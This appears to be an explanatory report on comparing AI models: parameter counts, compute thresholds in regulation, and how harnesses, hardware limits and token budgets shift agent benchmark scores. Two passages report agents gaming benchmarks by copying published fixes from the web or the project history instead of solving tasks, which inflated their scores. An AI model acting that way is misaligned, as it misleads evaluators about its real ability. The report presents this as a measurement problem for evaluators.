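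In Li's fits, a tenfold increase in parameters added 15.1 points to the score among dense models and 14.5 among MoE models, counting their total parameters. When Li fitted one line to all 93 models, the increase was 15.9 points. It can exceed the increase in both groups only if the MoE models, which are larger on average, score higher than the dense line would predict for their total size. If the folk rule held for facts, Kimi K2 Thinking would instead score about 11 points lower than a dense model with a trillion parameters. The comparison is rough because the largest dense models in the set are much smaller than the largest MoE models, but it is clear evidence against the rule.

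The total parameter count is the better guess at an MoE model's dense equivalent for recalling facts. There is less evidence on reasoning, and 179 billion is only a number between two limits.

### "Effective" parameters and four-bit weights

Some developers now advertise an adjusted parameter count. Google labels its Gemma 3n models for phones and laptops E2B and E4B, where E stands for "effective". The E4B model has about 8 billion parameters. Roughly half of them are tables of vectors for individual tokens, which a device can keep in ordinary memory and look up as needed, so only about 4 billion parameters have to be in fast memory. The label therefore describes hardware requirements. It doesn't mean that the model performs like a typical model with 4 billion parameters, and anyone who compares the two is comparing E4B with a model half its full size.

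Parameters also vary in how much storage they take up. Willison (2025) notes in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model takes up 594 GB, while its predecessor Kimi K2, which also has a trillion parameters, took up 1.03 TB. That is about 4.8 bits per parameter for the newer model and 8.2 for the older one. Moonshot stores most of the newer model's weights as four-bit integers, each of which can take only 16 values.

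Moonshot rounded the weights to four bits during training so that the model could adapt. This is safer than rounding them afterwards, as some providers do to save money, because the model never comes to depend on finer distinctions. Moonshot says the format doesn't reduce quality. There can't be much room to round further, at least without losing facts. Li cites estimates that models store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a four-bit weight can hold at most four.

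### How fast capability per parameter is rising

The best-known estimate is the "Densing Law", according to which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model could match last year's models with less than a tenth of their parameters. The rate seems unlikely to hold for long. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, but that is a tenfold gain in about three years, while doubling every 3.5 months would give more than a thousandfold gain.

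Models of a given size have still improved a lot, and Li measured this improvement on several benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month among 30 open-weight models, a rate that would add about 24 points in a year with no increase in size. Size alone explained only 52% of the variation in scores on that test. On MMLU, which relies more on knowledge, size explained 71% and scores rose by 0.6 points a month.

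On Li's own factual questions, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the Densing Law would predict 1.29. Li's explanation is that a model can find more compact ways to do arithmetic or follow instructions, but it has to use space to store a fact like the year a particular museum opened, because that can't be worked out from anything else. Recall is therefore the one widely tested ability for which a parameter count means about the same thing for a 2023 model as for a 2026 model.

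Li then used the relationship in reverse, to estimate the sizes of closed models from their factual knowledge. Nine times out of ten, the true size should be within about a factor of three of the estimate, but training after pretraining can cause larger errors. The method gives an estimate of 18 billion parameters for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and 490 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion.

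Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 236 billion parameters, with an upper limit of 753 billion. scaling01 puts it near 1.5 trillion, based on a remark by the chief executive of the software company Cursor. Li warns that the method underestimates recent Opus models because they often decline to answer obscure questions. For GPT-5.4, Li's estimate of 1.1 trillion is reasonably close to scaling01's, which is also near 1.5 trillion. Most published sizes of closed models are guesses of this quality, which limits the reliability of any comparison that depends on them.

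### Training compute as the other measure of size

Training compute combines the size of a model with the amount of text it learned from. For pretraining, the usual approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with Kimi's 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of 179 billion parameters, Kimi's equal under the folk rule, would need 1.6 × 10²⁵ for the same text. Reinforcement learning requires further computation, as does producing the teacher's outputs for distillation.

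Compute is a better measure than parameters in one respect, since it reflects how long a model was trained as well as its size. Epoch AI calls compute "a useful proxy" for capability. But the same amount of compute produces more capable models over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth of the compute it took a year earlier. If that continues, a level of capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in a little over 15 months.

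In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that training compute figures no longer indicated the same level of capability as before. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

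Outsiders have misjudged how much compute was used to train a model. Willison (2025) quotes a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and the exceptions may be the most important models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, saw the news as bad for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes, replied there that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. But Nesov cut an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models from about 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion. Nesov also suggested that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have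 since become three times as efficient, a competitor would still need 10²⁶ to match it. On those assumptions, a limit at 10²⁶ would still barely cover the strongest models.

### Laws that set duties by compute

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to 机器之心. The hypothetical 15-trillion-token training run for Kimi would fall below both thresholds, but the dense model that the folk rule treats as Kimi's equal would exceed the EU's.

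*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports rules of this kind, arguing that compute should serve as a first filter. The filter would identify models that might be risky and trigger notification and testing, and the tests would then determine what precautions a developer has to take. For this purpose, compute has two advantages over a test score. A developer can calculate it from its chips and schedule before there is a model to test. It is also harder to manipulate, because a developer could lower a test score by prompting its model badly or training it to refuse, but could lower compute only by training the model less.

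How much a developer must give up to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations depends on how far its planned model exceeds it. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations can cut that to 0.9 × 10²⁶ and, if efficiency improves sixfold a year, make up the difference in about six weeks. Compute can also go into experiments, synthetic training data or a larger teacher model, and a rule that counts only the final training run may miss all of that. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but less and less of its effect is visible in the total for any one run.

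A fixed threshold therefore goes wrong in two opposite ways. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed it. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds. But as algorithms improve, capable models can be trained with less compute than the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

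IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports an argument by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own would miss some capable models. He says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to bring in more of its own models than of theirs. Some Claude models must then lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs, covered by the EU's threshold but not by the American ones.

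The investor David Sacks objects that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with the same limit of 10²⁵, would eventually apply to start-ups far from the frontier (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Both sides have a point, because they want the threshold to do different things. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced developers has to rise as everybody's compute grows, whereas one meant to catch any model that can do a certain amount of harm has to fall as training gets more efficient, and will eventually cover a very large number of models.

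Pretraining loss would avoid part of the problem, since it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what the finished model can do, such as a capability index. Regulators would then be relying on test scores again, and on the harnesses and budgets used to produce them.

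## How much of an agent's score comes from its tools and harness?

The share varies too much for a single figure to be useful. Swapping one well-built harness for another usually changes the score by a few points, often no more than rerunning the same test would. Some pairings of model and harness gain or lose 10 to 20 points, and a harness that doesn't suit the task can cut a model's score by half or more.

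### What "with tools" can mean

Developers may report scores "with tools" for two models that had no tools in common. The label can mean that a model could search the web, run code, edit files, or give part of the job to a helper agent. Search supplies facts the model doesn't know. Running code lets it calculate exactly and test its own work. A helper agent can read a hundred files and report back without filling the main model's context window.

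The label "no tools" is just as imprecise. SWE-bench describes the set-up on its leaderboard for comparing language models as "No tools, no special scaffold structure", but the harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command-line shell, which lets it read, search and edit files and run programs. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, also describes using a command-line harness "without any specific tools".

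On software repair, specialised tools add little to what the newest models can do with a shell. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent with only a shell, 36 or 37 in Claude Code with its full set of tools, and 38 in OpenCode, an open-source product. They also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with some tools removed. It solved 35 or 36 tasks with all the tools, and stayed within one task of that when they removed either the file-editing tools or the shell. It always had one of the two, so these results don't show what it could do with no tools.

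Web access matters much more on this benchmark because agents can use it to download the published fix instead of writing their own. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed internet access, agents did this in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

The same tools can be harder for some models to use than for others. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested agents on simulated medical work. In one experiment, models had to find tools with a search function and then call them through a general-purpose command. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found tools but called them by name instead, which the harness rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations and tripled the tokens used, although the score stayed the same. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower on all four kinds of task. Having more tools doesn't always help. Zhang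 and colleagues cite a case at the software company Vercel where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

### What a harness decides at each step

Wang and colleagues define a harness as three procedures, C, U and T, that run in a loop. If s is the current state of the work (the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget), each step goes like this:

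context = C(s)

action = the model's response to that context

result and new s = U(s, action)

stop if T(new s) = 1

The model controls only the second line. In a bug fix, the harness makes these decisions:

1. It chooses the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model will see. The instructions and tool descriptions took up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, and each harness sent them again at every step.
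2. It limits the length of the model's reply, which might be a request to run the project's tests.
3. It checks the request and carries it out. If something fails, it can try again, pass on the raw error message or explain the error.
4. It adds the result to the history, and may summarise older steps to save space.
5. It decides whether to stop, for example because the model says it has finished or has used up its steps.

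Any of these decisions can cause a model to fail tasks. Claude Code's length limit cut off replies from Qwen3.8-27B in 52 trials, and the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, and 34 of its trials ended with a cut-off reply. The model failed 33 of them. On the 445 easier tasks that Liu and Han scored, this model did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The cut-off replies probably explain part of the gap. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 when the limit was raised on the affected tasks, though a gain of that size could be due to chance.

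The same component can also matter to one model and not to another. Wang and colleagues built a harness with parts they could switch off. Removing the written plan made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on browser tasks, but GPT-OSS-120B typically stopped after 63 turns instead of about 176 without it, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did need summaries. Without them, it ran out of context on 67 of 72 attempts at the browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%.

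### Zhang and colleagues' experiment

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues published the experiment behind their claim that harnesses often cause more variation than models. They gave GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, sampled to keep the benchmark's mix of difficulties. Each attempt had at most 50 steps. They built three harnesses:

- The minimal harness sends the whole history in order, describes every tool at length, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call.
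- The improved harness summarises older steps and retrieves the most relevant ones. It offers fewer tools, with shorter descriptions, and retries failed calls.
- The full harness also makes the model check its work at every step, watches for repeated actions and contradictions, and can return to an earlier state.

They ran every combination twice. The scores below are the averages of the two runs, in percent:

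| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

Each variance is measured around the mean of its own row or column. GLM-5.1, for example, averages 58.17, so its variance is:

[(52.5 − 58.17)² + (56.5 − 58.17)² + (65.5 − 58.17)²] ÷ 3 ≈ 29.56

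Averaging the last row and then the last column gives the headline result:

harness variance = (12.17 + 13.72 + 29.56) ÷ 3 ≈ 18.48

model variance = (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.37

ratio = 18.48 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 7.8

The ranking also changed with the harness. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Comparing each pair of models across each pair of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the two models swapped places in six of them.

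### How much the ratio depends on the design

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar strength and harnesses that differed. When they selected the models, their scores on a public coding leaderboard were 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. Both choices raise the ratio. Adding a hypothetical fourth model that trailed the average by 15 points in every harness would lower it from 7.8 to about 0.4, while leaving out the minimal harness would lower it to about 3.3. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much harnesses matter in general, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength.

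The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. With three harnesses, any two models can swap places in at most two of the three comparisons between harnesses, so six is the maximum possible here. However, three random rankings would also produce six reversals about 47% of the time. Three of the six also depend on half-point gaps, each equal to one attempt in 200.

Noise is a further problem. No combination's score changed by more than a point between its two runs, which is unusually steady. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores from single runs of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

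Repeating the same 100 tasks can't show whether the ranking would hold on another 100. Liu and Han found that swapping the model typically changes the outcome of 26% of the hardest tasks. If two equally good models differ on 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those is equally likely to favour either one, their scores will typically differ by about √26, or 5 points. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the best and worst models are 3, 2.5 and 5 points apart in the three harnesses, so the experiment doesn't establish which model is best in any of them.

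The evidence for an effect of the harness is stronger. Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, and in both runs all three models scored higher with the improved harness than with the minimal one, and higher still with the full one.

### Harnesses that people actually use

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning an identical combination. No harness was consistently best across the models.

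One of their results shows how easily variation between runs can be mistaken for a harness effect. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant lead. Across both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

These results are evidence against a large penalty for simple harnesses. Like Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent never summarises the history, and it has only one tool. Yet across four models it averaged within 0.2 points of Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues might have found a smaller gap if they had allowed more than 50 steps. They report that agents in their minimal harness often reached a plausible fix but ran out of steps. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent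 and 104 in Claude Code.

In other experiments, the model mattered more than the harness. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeat runs for 18%. The ratio that Zhang and colleagues put at 7.8 ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 across the four kinds of medical task. Wang and colleagues' models were not matched for strength, so the result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' narrower claim. Liu and Han's scores allow a closer test, because four of their models (the two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview) have averages within 10 points of one another on the hardest tasks. The same calculation for these four gives a ratio of about 0.44.

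Wang and colleagues also found that, on tasks that required an answer, the harnesses differed mostly in how often the agent delivered one. For a given model, the share of attempts with an answer varied by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered in every harness, its scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. A low score in one of these harnesses often meant that the agent had run out of time or failed to submit, which is little evidence of whether the model could work out the answer.

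Harnesses affect cost more dependably than success rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The same model's success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success.

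### Where the largest published gaps come from

Papers and leaderboards report much larger harness effects, though some are better supported than others. One of the most striking is for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Scale Labs, part of the company that released the benchmark, published the first figure on its leaderboard, which tests every model in the same harness. The second figure is less well sourced. Zhang and colleagues took both from Morph (2026), a vendor whose own search agent competes on the benchmark, and Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% as self-reported. The 9.5-point gap may therefore reflect differences in other settings as well as the harness.

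Self-reported scores aren't always higher than standardised ones. Quesma's chart shows a self-reported score of 57.7% for GPT-5.4, while Morph lists it at 59.1% in Scale's standard harness. As of November 2026, Morph lists the best standardised score as 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the best vendor-reported score as 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. That 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness, because the models differ.

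The widest gaps come from the HAL leaderboard's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which covers 50 of the benchmark's tasks. Zhang and colleagues compare its results for SWE-Agent, a harness designed for software repair, with those for HAL's general-purpose harness. With the general-purpose harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. The unsuitable harness made Sonnet and GPT-5 look much weaker but left Sonnet's 22-point lead unchanged. It changed how both compared with o4-mini, which lost about 14 points more than either.

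The figures of 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified come from the Epoch AI newsletter that also recommends a standard harness for comparing models. The newsletter gives them as "up to" 11% and 15%, so they are the largest differences, not typical ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark flawed and notes that Epoch "significantly upgraded" its harness in February 2026, so a rise in its published scores across that date could partly reflect the new harness.

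Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, show similar gaps between harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex. According to Vats and Golev, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another in the benchmark's own paper, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

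The clearest reversal comes from *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style workflows in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored 78.5% and 78.1% respectively. Opus therefore led by about 14 points in Claude Code and trailed by about 8 in Codex. GLM-5.1's score barely changed with the harness here, yet it was the most sensitive of the three models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A model's sensitivity to the harness evidently varies between experiments, so testers can't measure it once and correct for it.

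*Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a study that found proprietary models do best in their own developer's harness, but the advantage can be small. Liu and Han put Opus 5.5's advantage in Claude Code at about 2 points on the easier tasks and found none on the hardest.

### Memory and processor limits

The computer the agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic tried six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit at all, and the score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict one.

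Under the strict limit, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, often because the agent briefly used too much memory and the system shut it down. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these failures to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, since most of the attempts that avoided these errors failed anyway. With still more resources, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

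Resource limits can favour one model over another. On a statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch, which took far less memory and gave them an advantage under those limits. Both approaches can succeed when the limits are generous.

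The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched the configuration. It also recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

### What benchmark papers disclose

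Readers often can't check how much of an agent's score comes from its tools and harness. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) spent an afternoon on two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model, about ten points apart, and couldn't work out which to cite. That led to their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They scored each paper on up to five items, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four that introduced ordinary question-and-answer or coding benchmarks.

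| Item | Agent benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The harness item, which the other benchmarks don't have, raises the agent average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. At 0.44, the item is above the average, and leaving it out would lower the agent score to 0.36. Most of the gap comes from cost and the identity of the benchmark.

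The audit is small, one person did all the scoring, and its standard is strict. A paper gets full marks for its harness only if it identifies the exact software image in which the agent ran, and none of the eight did. These papers introduced the benchmarks, some before today's harnesses existed, so newer reports of results may do better. Even so, none of the eight reported the cost of running its agents in any form, so a reader can't tell whether a high score came from one attempt or many.

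### When a shared harness ranks models fairly

A shared harness can lower every score and still put the models in the right order, as the results for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 illustrate. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make this precise. They estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/n + MH/h + R/(n × h))

M is the variance between models that persists across harnesses and tasks. MT measures how much models differ in which tasks they succeed on, MH measures how much they differ in which harnesses suit them, and R is the remaining variation. There are n tasks and h harnesses. The formula has no term for a harness's overall quality because a harness that helps or hurts every model equally doesn't change their order.

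Adding tasks reduces the error from model-task interaction (MT) and residual variance (R), but not from model-harness interaction (MH). If MH equals the variance between models (M), a test with one harness can't exceed a reliability of 0.5 however many tasks it includes. With four harnesses, the limit rises to 0.8. In HAL's data, Hardy and colleagues found that even an infinite number of similar tasks would add at most 0.10 to any benchmark's reliability for ranking models, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The reliability for ranking complete agents, including their harnesses, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99.

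The estimated agreement between two harnesses on the order of the models ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench. Even on CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from first to last among four Claude models when the harness changed. This is possible because the estimate covers 34 models, and two harnesses can produce a similar overall order while ranking a few closely matched models differently.

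Three of the models that Liu and Han tested on the 45 hardest tasks show both situations. The figures are the average number of tasks solved:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |

Testing in any one of these harnesses would correctly rank Opus first, because its lead of at least 11 tasks is larger than any harness effect in the table. The order of the other two models depends on the harness. They tie in Claude Code, HY4-Preview leads by 4.5 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek leads by 4.5 in OpenCode.

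A tester who used only one of these harnesses could easily mistake such a lead for a stable difference between the models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Those runs reduce the effect of chance, but each one repeats whatever advantage the harness gives one model, so they would strengthen the mistaken impression. For two models this close, running both in a second harness would be more informative than another 30 runs in the first.

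## How the token budget changes which model looks stronger

A larger token budget changes a comparison if it helps one model more than the other. Extra tokens add almost nothing for any model on some benchmarks but ten points or more on others, where newer models usually make better use of them. A small budget can therefore hide how far ahead a new model is. "The same budget" is also ambiguous, because the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts on two models.

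### Ways to spend more tokens on one task

- With longer reasoning, the model writes out more intermediate work before it answers.
- In a longer session with tools, it takes more steps, such as running a program, reading the error and changing the code.
- With repeated submissions, it hands in an answer, keeps working and hands in another.
- With parallel attempts, it starts the same task several times independently. A majority vote then picks the most common answer, or a selector, such as another model or a set of tests, picks the most promising one.

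The best way to use tokens depends partly on the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared different ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same token budgets on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, picking the best of several attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while revising one attempt in a loop solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93% and picking the best of several attempts solved 78%.

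Parallel attempts can also change the gap between two models. Suppose one model answers each question correctly on 70% of attempts and another on 55%, and all wrong attempts at a question give the same answer. A majority vote over five independent attempts raises the scores to 84% and 59%, so the gap grows from 15 points to about 24. If one correct attempt out of five is enough, both models score above 98% and the gap nearly disappears.

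### "High" effort is not a fixed amount

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high and "xhigh". *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use the same names for different mechanisms. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in their instructions. Qwen3's reasoning stops when it reaches a token limit. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget on each problem. The number of levels differs too. According to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have four, Gemini 3.1 Pro stops at high, and most models have only one.

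*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports how many tokens two models used at each level. A model's score is the percentage of 200 questions on which it got a whole sequence of six events right, and its token count is the average for its initial answers.

| Effort | GPT-6.1 Sol: tokens | Score | Gemini 3.8 Flash: tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 520 | 59.5 | 1,841 | 15.5 |
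| Medium | 1,266 | 67.0 | 5,345 | 21.5 |
| High | 3,330 | 74.0 | 5,870 | 8.0 |

Gemini used more tokens at low effort than Sol did at medium, and its score fell by more than half from medium to high. Similarly, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort sometimes used up its 64,000-token output limit before it finished answering. The experimenters ran it at medium instead, and it beat two other models running at high. Running all three at high effort would have put Gemini at a disadvantage.

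Even within one model, a higher reasoning effort level does not always give better results. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it solved five tasks that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved. Each level was run only once, so some of this is chance. Cost rises more reliably with effort. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off can also be expensive. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

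Higher effort may raise scores partly because the model reads published solutions more often. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol read the published fix in the project's history on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed that history and restricted internet access, its xhigh score fell from 77% to 59%.

### McFadyen and colleagues' experiment

The most detailed evidence on token budgets comes from the June 2026 experiment by McFadyen and colleagues. It tested 12 models on seven benchmarks, though no benchmark included all 12. It tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the five main benchmarks, ten on a set of 71 hacking challenges, and five on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

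On the main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, the harness only confirmed that it had saved each answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. A separate model ended attempts that kept producing equivalent answers. Effort was set to xhigh for Anthropic's models and high for OpenAI's, and all had a cap of 16,000 reasoning tokens per response.

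The results are success curves, which plot average score against the number of tokens used. A curve can never fall, because a task still counts as solved if the model finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one.

McFadyen and colleagues then measured how much each benchmark's average score rose between the usual published budget and their own. Where published budgets varied, they started from the upper end. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases it took:

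| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64K | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16K | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The error ranges are nearly as large as the gains, or larger. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, contributed only 12 problems, so its gain is about 1.4 problems, and newer models may have been trained on some of these public problems. The evidence is better for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. McFadyen and colleagues used 100 of those questions.

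Terminal-Bench's small gain is misleading because its token budget rose by little more than a third. Its score rose more per tenfold increase in budget than the score on Humanity's Last Exam did. The "usual" budget is also an estimate, converted from time limits, and the low end of its range is under a million tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Whether a standard programming test misses much therefore depends on which token budget the tester treats as standard. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely moved although the budget grew 625-fold.

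On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though a rise of only 0.3 points over the last doubling was enough to count as improving. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* provides stronger evidence, since models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

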